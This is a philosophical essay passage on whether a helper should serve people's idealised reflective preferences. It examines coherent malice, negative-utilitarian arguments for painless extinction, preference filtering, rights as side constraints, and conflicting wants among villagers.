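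In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tended to see whatever they themselves considered good as part of someone's "true self", the person he really is deep down. They asked people about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self.

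The study was about the man's true self, not what he would want after reflection, but the two ideas are similar enough for the result to be a concern here. A liberal friend may sincerely believe that the man would give up his belief if he thought it through, while a friend from his church may believe that he would keep it and resist the attraction. Both think they are taking his side, but if neither asks him, the idealised preference each tries to satisfy may be little more than the friend's own view of what is good.

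These findings weaken the practical case for acting on a guess about what the man would want, though they don't show that there is no fact about it. They also give helpers a good reason to ask people whenever they can. Helpers can ask many people at once. In 2019 IDinsight, a research organisation, surveyed about 2,000 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. GiveWell has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give people money, and it wanted to know how the people affected would compare them. Interviewers asked respondents, for example, to choose between a programme that would save lives in their community and one that would give cash to many families. Respondents tended to value saving young children more than saving older people, and some chose saving lives however much cash was on offer.

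GiveWell then combined these answers with other people's to set its own weights. It chose to give 60 per cent of the weight to a survey of donors, 30 per cent to the survey in Ghana and Kenya, and 10 per cent to the views of its staff. The recipients therefore influenced the result, but less than the donors did.

The survey also recorded what respondents said they wanted after a short interview about choices that many had probably never considered. Someone who refuses any amount of cash in exchange for one life may hold that view firmly, or may not have thought about how many lives the cash could save by paying for food and medicine. An interviewer would have to come back, go through the implications with him and ask again to find out which is true. Even then, she would know only what he wanted after two conversations.

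## Whether careful reflection could lead someone to want everyone dead

Nothing in the experiments on reflection is very alarming. People corrected some of their gambles, and students who read about the ethics of meat bought a little less of it. But a helper who promises to serve whatever a person would want on reflection makes that promise before she knows what the person would want. Suppose Ruth expects to choose between a roof and a clinic, then discovers that Hugh, after reading every book and thinking for as long as he liked, would want everyone dead.

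Someone could reflect carefully and end up wanting everyone dead for either of two reasons. He might not care about other people, or might enjoy hurting them, without any false belief or bad inference that reflection could correct. Or he might care about them very much and conclude that it would be kindest if they all stopped existing.

### Coherent malice

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought people could use reason to discover facts and work out how to get what they want, but not, by itself, to decide what to want. Someone with this preference needn't hold any false belief that reasoning could correct. Hume wasn't recommending the preference, and he wrote in the same passage that it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own ruin to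 spare a stranger some slight unease. He thought that feelings such as sympathy, rather than reason, keep most people from wanting such destruction.

The best-known modern example comes from Gibbard's (1999) *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. His Caligula aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is also ideally coherent, meaning that he knows the relevant facts, reasons without error, and has preferences that fit together. The historical Caligula presumably wanted other things too, such as admiration, and a friend might have talked him out of some of his cruelty by warning him that his guards would murder him. Gibbard's Caligula would already have taken that risk into account.

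This Caligula wouldn't want everyone dead, because dead people don't suffer. But a man who cared only about silence might want everyone dead once he realized that people make most of the noise.

Street calls such characters *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Rawls, for example, imagined a man whose greatest pleasure is counting blades of grass. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain unless it will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this clearly irrational, but Street disagreed in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

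The answer may depend on how a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays feels when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two readings that Street distinguished and argues for a third. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, so he isn't a good example of one coherent person. In the second, he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, but then it is hardly agony. In the third, which is the hardest to accept, he hates every minute of the operation and still never regrets arranging it.

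Street's defence is roughly that people haven't imagined these characters in enough detail. They picture someone like themselves with one strange habit, and expect him to come to his senses. A coherent eccentric would be more like a visitor from another planet, and it is easier to believe that different things matter to someone like that. This is more persuasive about the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays than about Caligula. The more fully people imagine Caligula, the less willing they are to call him merely different. Their reluctance may show that he has made a mistake, or only that they would oppose him.

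### Ending suffering by ending everyone

Vera has spent thirty years relieving pain as a nurse. She comes to accept negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimize total suffering and that happiness doesn't count. Karl Popper had similarly proposed replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler who aims only to minimize suffering and has a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If he leaves people alone, some of them are bound to suffer before they die naturally, even if only from toothache. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so his aim makes it his duty to kill everyone, however little they would have suffered and however happy they would have been.

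Smart thought that we would all call a ruler wicked for killing everyone to end suffering. Doing so also seems to violate Popper's two other principles, tolerance towards the tolerant and opposition to tyranny. Smart replied that a simpler justification for these principles is that tyranny leads to misery in the long run. That justification doesn't apply if the ruler kills everyone, because nobody would be left to suffer. Anyone who values the principles for their own sake would still have to explain why they should outweigh the end of all suffering.

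Vera could hold a more moderate view and still want everyone dead. Some philosophers have argued, from premises that look plausible, that no amount of happiness for other people can make up for one life of sufficiently deep suffering. On this view a toothache wouldn't justify using the weapon, but if life goes on for long, somebody will almost certainly have a life that bad.

Vera could also believe that killing is wrong whatever its consequences. She would then refuse to use the weapon, but she might still hope for an asteroid to end all life before anyone noticed it. A rule against killing answers Smart's objection, which concerns an act, but it doesn't change what Vera wants. A friend who could deflect the asteroid, and who wanted to do what Vera would like, would let it hit.

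Most people would deflect it, and not only for the sake of those alive now. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen notes that many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the billions of deaths, but agree less on what those reasons are. Smart pointed to the happiness in the lives the weapon would cut short. He added in a footnote that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he found this feeling metaphysically odd. Vera would reply that the unborn aren't missing anything.

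### Replacing everyone with happier beings

Traditional utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness and try to make the result as large as possible. Smart thought this theory did better in such cases because it counts what the victims lose. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that the theory has an equally serious problem, because it implies that someone should kill everyone and replace them with new beings if the new beings would have even slightly more well-being in total.

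The figures below are invented to show how the two theories come apart.

| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and new beings take over | 111 | 50 | 61 |

A negative utilitarian looks only at the suffering, so she ranks everyone dying as the best option and replacement as the worst. A traditional utilitarian ranks them the other way round, but neither would let humanity go on. Knutsson also imagines a paradise with no suffering. Traditional utilitarianism would require people to destroy it if that made room for a slightly better one, but negative utilitarianism would not.

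Defenders of both theories can say that the killing wouldn't be as bad as it sounds. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humanity giving way to wiser and happier successors, and pictures a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, though he may have meant a gradual and peaceful change. If everyone chose to make way for the robots, the case would seem much less repugnant, which suggests that the main objection is to killing people who want to live.

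Negative utilitarians can reply that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. Knutsson mentions vets who put down injured animals and police officers who shoot someone about to commit murder. But most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither suffering badly, like the animals, nor threatening anyone, like the would-be murderer.

Knutsson also thinks there would be less to lose than people suppose. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from –10 to 10 and gave caged hens –8 and –7. If the world's animals fare badly enough, the world already contains more suffering than happiness, and a traditional utilitarian would agree with Vera that painless extinction is better than carrying on.

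He goes further and doubts that anyone is ever happy in the relevant sense. When he examines his own experiences, he finds none that are better than neutral. He thinks an afternoon at a spa is pleasant only because he has fewer discomforts than usual. If he is right, every figure in the happiness column should be zero, and the two theories would rank outcomes the same way and both favour extinction. Most people would say that some of their experiences are better than neutral. Knutsson suspects that the disagreement is partly about how to label experiences, and isn't sure what more either side can say.

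Another answer is that killing everyone would rarely turn out for the best. If only humans died, suffering wild animals might take their place, with nobody left to help them. If all animals died, new ones might evolve. People with unusual aims also have strong reasons to compromise with everyone else if they want to achieve anything. A more exotic argument is that Vera's choice is evidence about what similar people would do. In a large enough universe, many of them may hold other values and face choices with equally high stakes. If she forces her values on everybody, she should expect more of them to do the same, in ways she would hate. Knutsson thinks these considerations help both theories about equally.

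Practical objections are less helpful to someone who promises to serve idealised preferences. The ordinary Vera should worry that new animals might evolve, but a fully informed Vera would know whether they will. If they won't, and the other practical objections also fail, she would still want everyone dead.

Utilitarians can also say that a good person would have firm habits against killing and would never calculate whether to kill everyone. Knutsson replies that killing everyone could still be the right act by the utilitarian standard, even if people with good habits wouldn't do it. He adds that if a utilitarian should ever calculate, she should when the stakes are this high.

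He concludes that the objection to negative utilitarianism gives nobody a reason to become a traditional utilitarian instead, but he doesn't claim that the objection fails. One could respond by rejecting both theories. Still, the comparison shows that Vera could want everyone dead out of great optimism about the robots rather than gloom.

### Whether they have made a mistake

Realists can say that Caligula is mistaken because suffering is bad, whatever he thinks of it, but it is harder to say what kind of mistake he is making. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, notes that two people could agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong needn't be ignorant of any natural fact, confused about a concept or bad at logic. To know the answer, people seem to need something like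 intuition, a power to grasp basic moral truths without the senses. On this view, Caligula lacks that power or has a faulty version of it.

Caligula will say the same about everyone else. Street compares realists who trust their own moral sense to people who are sure they hold the winning lottery ticket. There are countless coherent sets of values, and if the truth doesn't depend on any of them, being born with the right one would be remarkably lucky. A realist can answer that this treats every set of values as equally likely to be right. She is more certain that torture is bad than of any premise in the lottery argument, so she sees no reason to set that belief aside before working out the odds. This seems a fair defence of keeping her belief, though it won't persuade Caligula, who can defend his own in the same way.

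Caligula might even concede that his aims are bad and ask why he should care. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a recent book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, agrees with Williamson that realism about value is easy to establish. It adds that many realists also wanted something his version doesn't provide, a fact that would settle what to do. If there are only facts about which aims are bad, Caligula can learn them all and still pursue his own.

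Realism doesn't guarantee that Vera is wrong, either. If preventing suffering matters more than anything else, she has discovered a terrible truth that the people who want to stop her have missed.

Constructivists hold that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from deliberating about it, and they reject independent truths about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* traces the term's use in moral theory to Rawls's lectures on Kant. Kantian constructivists think that certain values follow from deliberation itself, so anyone who deliberates well enough will have them. Humean constructivists think that deliberation only works out the implications of whatever values a person starts with.

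Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that Caligula can't value anything without valuing himself as someone who sets ends, and that he must then value other people for the same reason. He could object that he values only his own humanity. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like languages, can't be private. On her view, if Caligula understands a victim who begs him to stop, he has to treat her pain as a reason to stop. But it seems possible to understand a reason without sharing it. Caligula enjoys his victim's pain because he knows it gives her a reason to want him to stop.

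Michael Smith tries to reach a similar conclusion from the nature of agency, an approach known as constitutivism. An agent forms beliefs and acts on desires, and an ideal agent does both well. These tasks can conflict. For example, a man who badly wants to believe his wife is faithful may manage it only by ignoring the evidence. So Smith thinks an ideal agent must have a strong desire not to interfere with his own reasoning. Since the agent also relies on his later self to reason well, this desire must cover his future reasoning too. Smith then argues that it would be arbitrary to limit the desire to oneself, so a fully rational person would also want not to interfere with other people's reasoning and choices, and would want to help ensure they can reason and choose at all.

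If this argument works, Caligula isn't fully rational, but its last step is doubtful. Caligula needs his future self to finish what he has started, but he doesn't need his victims in the same way, so he has a reason to limit his concern to himself. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) examines what constitutivism would require if it were true, without addressing whether it is. This matters because an argument that rules out Caligula may not rule out Vera.

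Smith's requirement seems to count against her. She can't use the weapon without interfering with everyone, and she can't hope for the asteroid while wanting people to go on reasoning. It is less clear that every Kantian has such an answer. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) examines Korsgaard's reason for rejecting theories that judge acts by their results. He had argued in an earlier book, *Kantian Consequentialism*, that Kant's own premises lead to such a theory. If he is right, a person could value humanity in everyone and still have to ask which results would be best.

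Humean constructivists such as Street accept that Caligula may have made no mistake. If he values only cruelty, and values it coherently, he has reason to be cruel. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* expresses a common unease about this view. If things are valuable for a person because he ends up valuing them on reflection, his inquiry could lead anywhere, even to making as many bricks as possible, and would be correct as long as he kept going. The same would be true if it led to killing everyone.

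Gibbard's position lies between these. He thinks calling an act wrong or irrational expresses a plan about what to do and feel, rather than reporting an independent fact. Someone who says Caligula has no reason to torture people is ruling out torture even if she had Caligula's character. She can say this sincerely without believing he has overlooked anything. This may be all most people need when they condemn him, but it gives them nothing that would change his mind.

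A helper doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it affects how risky it is to promise to serve whatever a fully rational person would want. If Smith or Korsgaard is right, she can make that promise and never end up working for Caligula. But neither argument seems strong enough for her to rely on that.

### Rejecting one's ideal self

Carlsmith tells the friend who feared becoming a Voldemort that he can also reject the parts of himself that would produce the villain, "however strong" they are, and work towards a different ideal.

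This is good advice if the friend can see what went wrong. Perhaps he slightly enjoys bossing people around, and over a thousand years of reflection this would grow into a wish to rule them and then to be rid of them. He already dislikes this about himself, so he can disown everything that grew out of it.

Vera's case is more difficult. She would come to want everyone dead because she can't bear other people's pain, which may be the trait she and her friends most admire. If she rejects her ideal self, she has to give up some of her compassion, deny that compassion leads to wanting everyone dead, or say that this conclusion is so awful that there must be an error somewhere. The last response isn't unreasonable, since people who use reflective equilibrium often give up a principle because of what it implies about a particular case, and few cases are clearer than this one.

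But if Vera may reject her ideal self because its conclusions horrify her, it is hard to see why other people may not do the same. A slave owner in 1800 might have foreseen that honest reflection would turn him into an abolitionist, been appalled, and rejected that self as a traitor to his family. A realist can say that Vera would be right to refuse and the slave owner wrong, while a subjectivist can say that they like Vera's refusal and hate the slave owner's.

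Rejecting the villain also changes what a helper should do. Suppose Hugh tells Ruth before he sails that if he would end up wanting everyone dead, she should ignore that version of him and fix the roof. Most people would probably leave the same instructions. Ruth can follow them by acting on what Hugh endorses now. If she serves the villain instead, because that is who Hugh would really become, she goes against her friend's wishes in favor of someone who doesn't exist.

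### Three claims about the person who wants everyone dead

It sounds damning to say that a theory supports Caligula. But this could mean any of three things:

- Everyone's death has value relative to him.
- It would be good for him if he brought it about.
- Other people should help him to do it.

A theory can imply one of these without implying the others.

If someone really would want everyone dead on reflection, subjectivists who rely on idealised preference have to accept that everyone's death has value relative to him. He then has a reason to pursue it, though it doesn't follow that anyone else does. Everyone's death is a catastrophe relative to nearly everyone else, so a subjectivist can justify locking him up, but she can't claim that he has made a mistake in his reasoning.

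Whether success would be good for him depends on which theory of welfare is right. If his life goes better whenever he gets something he would want with full information, and he wants this more than anything, then killing everyone could benefit him. If only desires about his own life count, it is much less likely to, since most of what he wants concerns other people. If hedonism is right, it depends on how much he enjoys it. Vera's case is stranger because she would be among the dead. On Heathwood's theory, which adds up the satisfied desires within a life, success would be good for her only if one great satisfaction at the last moment outweighed all the ordinary ones she would miss. She might not care, since, like the father who died for his sons' education, she isn't doing it for her own benefit.

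Even if someone who on reflection wanted everyone dead would benefit from getting what he wants, it doesn't follow that anyone should help him. A burglar may be better off after stealing a painting, but that doesn't oblige his neighbours to help him steal it.

Only a standard for helping can imply that others should help a person who would, on reflection, want everyone dead, and the broad idealised-preference standard does imply this. A helper who aims at everything the person would want if informed is committed to helping bring about everyone's death, unless she filters out some preferences or has a stronger duty to somebody else. The table shows what each account implies about such a person.

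| Account | Valuable relative to him? | Good for him? | Should others help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism about value, using idealised preferences | Yes | Not settled | Not settled |
| Welfare as getting whatever one would want on reflection | Not settled | Yes | Not settled |
| Welfare as getting what one would want for one's own life | Not settled | Only if the aim is about his own life | Not settled |
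| Helping people get whatever they would want on reflection | Not settled | Not settled | Yes |
| Helping people on terms they endorse now | Not settled | Not settled | Only if he already approves |
| Realism about value | Only if it really is valuable | Not settled | Not settled |

The objection is therefore stronger against the helper's promise than against the theories people use to defend it. Someone who believes that value depends on idealised preferences can still refuse to help Caligula. And a realist who decides to respect people by giving them whatever they would want on reflection has the same problem as a subjectivist who does so.

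Reflective endorsement avoids part of the problem. Hugh doesn't want anyone dead, so a helper who goes by what he approves of now won't kill anyone, whatever he would want after a thousand years of reflection. But if Caligula has already thought it over and approves of himself, the helper has the same difficulty with him as with Cohen's Mafioso.

### A helper who reaches the same end alone

A helper who follows her own view of what is good could also want everyone dead, as Smart's ruler does. He thinks suffering is bad for people, and killing everyone would spare them all of it. He is acting on this view, not serving a villain or guessing at anyone's informed preferences. Smart suggested that if negative utilitarianism were true, the ruler would be the saviour of mankind, and of the animals too.

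Vera could become such a helper herself. So could a traditional utilitarian who found a way to produce happier beings, or a realist who was certain she had seen the truth about value. A grandmother who believes in wildflowers and long walks is much less dangerous because of her beliefs, but further reflection might change them, as it changed Vera's.

In one respect, it is riskier for a helper to follow her own view of value. A helper who serves idealised preferences will want to kill everyone only if somebody she is helping would want it on reflection. A helper who follows her own view could want to even if none of them would. She can adopt a rule against killing, but so can a helper who serves preferences. Smart's ruler could also have asked people whether they wanted to be killed to spare them toothache, and nearly all of them would have said no.

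## Which reflective wants a helper may refuse to serve

People's wish to go on living is an obvious reason not to help someone who wants them all dead. But a helper might also give his wish no weight, hold that nobody may kill people whatever anyone wants, or simply decline to help. Each option lets her keep serving most of what people would want on reflection. She adopted that standard to keep her own view of value out of her decisions, however, and the options differ in how much of it they bring back in.

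We can try them on three people. One wants everyone dead, whether from malice, like Gibbard's Caligula, or from pity, like Vera. Another wants to keep counting the blades of grass in his garden, though unlike Rawls's grass-counter, he gets no pleasure from it. The third, Owen, wants to ruin his health by drinking, without hurting anyone else. Suppose all three have reflected for as long and as carefully as anyone could ask, and haven't changed their minds.

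### When there are enough sadists

If the helper adds up what everyone wants, she won't work for Caligula. Suppose eight billion people each have a desire to live with a strength of 1,000. Caligula's desire for them to die would need a strength of more than eight trillion to outweigh theirs.

But this protects people only while the wants against harming them outweigh the wants for it. Suppose that a great many sadists, scattered across the universe, want there to be suffering in one patch of desert, though they will never see it or find out what happens there. A man lives there. His want not to suffer has a strength of 1,000, and each sadist's want that he suffer has a strength of 1. A thousand sadists would produce a tie, so by this reasoning the helper should start hurting the man when one more sadist is born.

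The method also goes wrong before that point. With 999 sadists the man still wins, but sparing him is worth only 1 (1,000 − 999). If someone else wants a cup of tea with a strength of 2, and the helper has time for only one of them, then by this method she should make the tea instead of sparing the man.

In the sum, the sadists' wish counts like any other. We could replace the sadists with distant beings who want a patch of desert covered in paperclips, and the man with a conservationist who wants it left as sand. The figures would be the same, but many people would be more willing to let the majority have its way. They object to the sadists' wish because it involves suffering, and that objection comes from their own values.

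One reply is that a man in agony might want his suffering to stop more than any number of sadists combined could want it to continue. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on preference utilitarianism discusses preferences against suffering that seem infinitely strong. If the man's preference is infinitely strong, no finite number of ordinary wishes can outweigh it, and these include other people's wishes to go on living. If killing everyone were the only way to prevent such agony, the helper would have to side with Vera, unless people's wish to live can be infinitely strong too.

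### Leaving preferences out

The helper could instead leave the sadists' wishes out of the sum, an approach called preference filtering. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences a society should try to satisfy, even if they survive full information and careful reasoning. He thinks utilitarians help people out of goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one man, however strong, could not oblige them to help him hurt another out of spite. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so his other preferences still count.

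This reason doesn't require the helper to say cruelty is bad for the sadist, because the filter affects only what society owes him. But the filter sorts people by their motives, so it excludes Caligula, who is malicious, but not Vera, who wants everyone dead out of goodwill, or the man who wants everyone dead only because he likes silence. Harsanyi thought a better theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward. He credited the philosopher Leonard Nelson with the idea, but regretted that Nelson had offered no clear test.

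In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of preference, regardless of the motives behind them. A *personal* preference is for goods or opportunities for oneself, and an *external* preference is about what other people get. In one of his examples, many healthy citizens would rather a scarce medicine went to a white man than to a black man who needs it more. If their wishes count, the black man may go without because of what his neighbours think of him, and Dworkin denied that this treats him as an equal. He also called it a kind of double counting, because the white patient benefits from his supporters' preferences as well as his own. H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice if each supporter is counted once.

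Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, raises a similar objection to counting kind wishes. If Bob wants Sally to be happy purely for her sake, then counting both his wish and her happiness counts her happiness more than once. Ng would add only the happiness Bob gets from seeing her happy, and concludes that we should aim at happiness instead of informed preferences. By the same reasoning, the desert sadists' wishes would count for nothing, because the sadists get no pleasure from suffering they never hear about, but Caligula's enjoyment would still count.

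A helper who ignored every preference about other people would refuse to serve the cruel wishes of Caligula, Vera and the desert sadists. But the helper would also ignore a brother's wish that his faraway sister not suffer, and the wish of the man who turns down a cruise to give humanity a better chance of Utopia. Voorhoeve describes a theory of Arneson's that similarly limits welfare to the self-regarding preferences a person would have if she were ideally rational. That may be a reasonable account of welfare, but a helper who used it to decide which wishes to serve would give the man the cruise even though he would rather help humanity.

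Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, finds five grounds in people's own preferences for disregarding some of them. First, people sometimes choose in ignorance, so their choices misrepresent what they want. Second, they sometimes wish they didn't have a preference, and would be glad if others ignored it. Third, they may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same. Fourth, one preference can depend on another that conflicts with it. For example, a sadist may enjoy kicking a man more than kicking a dog because the man has greater dignity. If society stopped recognising that dignity, the sadist would lose what he enjoyed, so Goodin thinks the sadist's own preferences imply that public policy should respect that dignity.

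These grounds would justify refusing many real people, but they give little reason to refuse someone who has finished reflecting, because he isn't ignorant and doesn't wish he were different. The desert sadists live too far away to gain anything from a truce with their victim. They also don't care about humiliating him, so a dog's pain would satisfy them equally.

Goodin's last ground, unlike the others, concerns why anyone counts preferences at all. He thinks respecting people's choices commits us to respecting their dignity, and he quotes Harsanyi's remarks about sympathy in support. He admits that filtering any further may require ideals that don't come from anyone's preferences.

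### Whether the filter is the helper's own will

If the helper chooses which preferences count, she seems to be imposing her will after all. The sadists want things as much as anyone else does, and she decided that their wishes shouldn't count.

Suppose a helper counts people's wants because she respects them as people with ends of their own. If one of them asks her to treat somebody else as worthless, she can't oblige him without giving up her reason for listening to him. Goodin compares this to Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. Someone who respects choices because she respects freedom has no reason to respect a choice to give up that freedom.

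I think this is a partial success for the filter, because it shows that the choice of what to exclude needn't be arbitrary. The respect is still the helper's own value, which Caligula doesn't share. But if respect was her only reason for helping him, he can't complain that she has taken away a claim to her help that he would have had without that respect.

The argument works best against people who hold others in contempt, like the citizens who want to keep medicine from a black man. But the desert sadists can say they despise nobody. They are happy for the helper to count their victim like anyone else, since they outnumber him. Vera respects the people she would kill and believes she would be doing them a favour. The disrespect seems to lie in hurting or killing people against their will, whatever the motive. A helper who objects to that can rule out the act itself without sorting anyone's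 preferences.

### Limits on what anyone may do

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Liberty Fund (2024) contrasts this with utilitarianism, which treats even respect for rights or preferences as something to maximise. Someone who maximised respect for the right not to be tortured would torture one man if that saved two others from torture. If the right is a side constraint, the helper may not torture him for the sake of two people, 1,001 sadists or a billion. She also may not help Vera, Caligula or the lover of silence kill anyone, whatever their motives.

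Harsanyi defends rights on weaker grounds. He thinks societies do better when people can rely on stable rights, with rare exceptions, because this affects what people expect and how they behave. If everyone knew that enough distant strangers could condemn any of them to torture, they would live in fear. Suppose a million people each want to be free of that fear with a strength of 1. The sadists would then need 1,001,001 supporters instead of 1,001. Harsanyi doesn't need to do this sum because he has already excluded the sadists' wants, but someone who relied only on his defence of rights would.

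Goodin objects that it is hard to say which parts of life rights should protect, because almost everything a person does affects somebody else. Mill tried to mark out the actions that concern only the person who performs them, but he had to use rights to define that category. Goodin also thinks that rights come into play too late. Suppose the helper counts the sadists' wishes, finds that they outweigh the man's, and then tells him not to worry because he has a right not to be tortured. She hasn't hurt him, but she has already disrespected him by counting those wishes.

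Dworkin also thought the insult that victims feel is pivotal to what an act of discrimination means, according to DeBell's *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*. Goodin's complaint doesn't require the man to feel insulted, because Goodin thinks attitudes can show disrespect even if nobody acts on them.

A more serious problem is that a limit on what the helper does may not cover what she allows. Suppose the man in the desert is dying of thirst, and the sadists want her to drive past. Driving on isn't torture, and if there are enough sadists, their wants outweigh his in the sum, so she would have to drive past. Similarly, a rule against killing doesn't require Vera's friend to deflect the asteroid. We could add a right to be rescued, but people disagree much more about that than about the right not to be tortured.

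### When nobody else is hurt

The grass-counter harms nobody and violates nobody's rights, so these grounds give the helper little reason to refuse him. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi sets aside what he calls spurious preferences, such as those of people whose neurosis makes them wash their hands many times a day against their own deeper preferences. If the grass-counter were like them, a friend should help him stop. But we have supposed that he still wants to count grass after careful reflection, so his preference seems as genuine as a novelist's wish to write.

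A realist may still say that counting grass is worthless, and that helping the man who wants to do it doesn't benefit him. A subjectivist can't dismiss him so quickly, since some of the things she loves would look just as silly to a visitor from another planet. If another man hoped and prayed that the number of tennis balls in a distant box was even, many people would gladly add a ball for him if the number were odd, though he would never find out.

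This takes them almost no effort, though, so it doesn't show how much weight they give to what he wants. If the box were at the bottom of the sea, and hiring a diver cost as much as a child's operation, most people would pay for the operation. They would probably choose it even if they learned that the man wanted his tennis ball more than the child wanted to get well.

Owen's case is harder because his drinking harms him. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict and concludes that we can learn what is in the addict's interest only from his own well-considered judgement, whether he decides to quit or keep taking the drug. Harsanyi's filter therefore doesn't exclude Owen's wish to drink. Rights don't rule out buying him whisky either, unless he has some he can't waive. Mill's argument about slavery might apply if drinking would destroy Owen's ability to make choices, but not if it would only shorten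 his life.

Owen's sister badly wants him to live. If her wish counts, it may outweigh his, and the helper would then refuse him for his sister's sake. But her wish is about what happens to somebody else, so a helper who left out all external preferences would have to ignore it. Dworkin's argument for leaving them out was about governments, not friends. Leaving them out protects the man in the desert, but it would also remove the best reason in the sum for not buying Owen a bottle.

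### Saying no

The helper could also refuse without claiming that the sum, a filter or anyone's rights require it. Harsanyi allows this to some extent, because he thinks people value being free from a morality that regulates every minute of their lives. He assigns this freedom a value, *V*, and allows a person to choose the less useful of two actions if the difference between them is no greater than *V*. Suppose spending Saturday with the grass-counter would be worth 20, reading a novel 15, and *V* is 6. The helper may read her novel, because the difference of 5 is less than *V*.

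But this freedom is too small to help her in the desert if the sadists' wishes count. With 10,000 sadists, hurting the man scores 9,000 more than leaving him alone, so a *V* of 6 makes no difference. She needs a freedom to decline that doesn't depend on the sum.

Most people assume that they have a right to refuse. A friend can refuse to buy Owen whisky without telling him that he is confused, or even that drinking is bad for him. She can accept that he knows what he wants and still decline to buy it. He can still walk to the shop, but if she poured his whisky down the sink, she would be doing more than declining to help. Shiffrin would call her refusal paternalistic if she meant it to make him drink less.

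The freedom to refuse has limits. Refusing to help Caligula doesn't stop him from hiring somebody else, and a helper who wants to interfere with him needs another ground, such as his victims' rights. Some helpers also have duties they can't decline. A librarian can't turn the grass-counter away because his project bores her. Ruth can refuse to spend Hugh's money on something dreadful, but she can't simply give it to a cause she prefers, because it is still his.

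The table shows whether each ground would let a helper refuse if she relied on nothing else.

| Ground | Wants everyone dead | Counts grass | Harms only himself | What the helper adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | Yes, unless enough others agree | Only if others have a stronger claim on her time | Only if others' wishes outweigh his | A way to compare strengths |
| Leaving out malice | Caligula yes, Vera no | No | No | A view of which motives count |
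| Leaving out external preferences | Yes | No | No | A view of which subjects count |
| Rights | Yes, if she would have to help kill | No | No, if he can consent | A view of what people owe each other |
| Freedom to decline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Her own reasons, whatever they are |

Declining depends most on the helper's own values, but a helper who declines also claims the least authority over others, because she decides only what she will do. Filtering can be more misleading, because a helper who filters may say that she is just giving people what they want, and they can't tell from the result which wants she left out.

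She can avoid much of this by using rights to decide what she won't do to anyone, and by openly refusing any other wants she can't bring herself to serve. If she finds the man dying of thirst in the desert, she can stop and give him water without counting the sadists who would prefer that she drive on. If they asked why, she could tell them that she had chosen to help him rather than them.

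## Helping many people whose reflective wants conflict

A helper who refuses to help sadists may still face a hard choice, because people with decent aims also want incompatible things. Suppose a farmer leaves a field to a village of 100 adults. In her will, she asks Ines, the trustee, to use it as the villagers would want on reflection, and Ines knows exactly what that is. However long they thought about it, 60 would want a football pitch and 40 an orchard, and the field is too small for both.

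None of the villagers has made a mistake or wants to hurt anybody, so Ines can't settle the matter by giving them more information or by leaving out malicious preferences. Being *impartial*, meaning that she gives a want the same weight whoever has it, isn't enough either, because she still has to disappoint somebody.

Ines could add up the wants on each side, broker a deal, or act only where the villagers agree. In each case she needs to know whose wants to consider. The will names the villagers, but someone who hopes to help everyone has to decide whom that includes.

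### Whose wants count

An unrestricted preference utilitarian counts everything that anyone would want on reflection. This seems the fairest way to help everyone, though it may mean counting the preferences of things that feel nothing. If a robot longed for paperclips and was miserable on days when nobody made any, many people would gladly make it a few. Most would lose their sympathy if the robot were instead an unmanned factory, with no feelings, whose software finds steel and turns it into paperclips. Yet the factory still works around obstacles and takes whichever option yields more paperclips, which is a large part of what it means to have a preference.

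If preferences count simply because they are preferences, it is hard to see why the factory's don't. Ines could say that only conscious beings count, but that condition wouldn't come from anybody's preferences. Without it, she may not know how to limit whose preferences count. People say that a virus or a company "wants" things because this helps them predict what will happen, and someone could say for the same reason that a forest fire wants dry wood. She could count only those who might one day help her in return, but that would also exclude babies.

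A better reason to require consciousness is that helping someone on their own terms involves seeing things from their point of view, and an unconscious factory doesn't have one. This seems right, but it means that Ines cares about points of view as well as preferences, so she has already added a value of her own.

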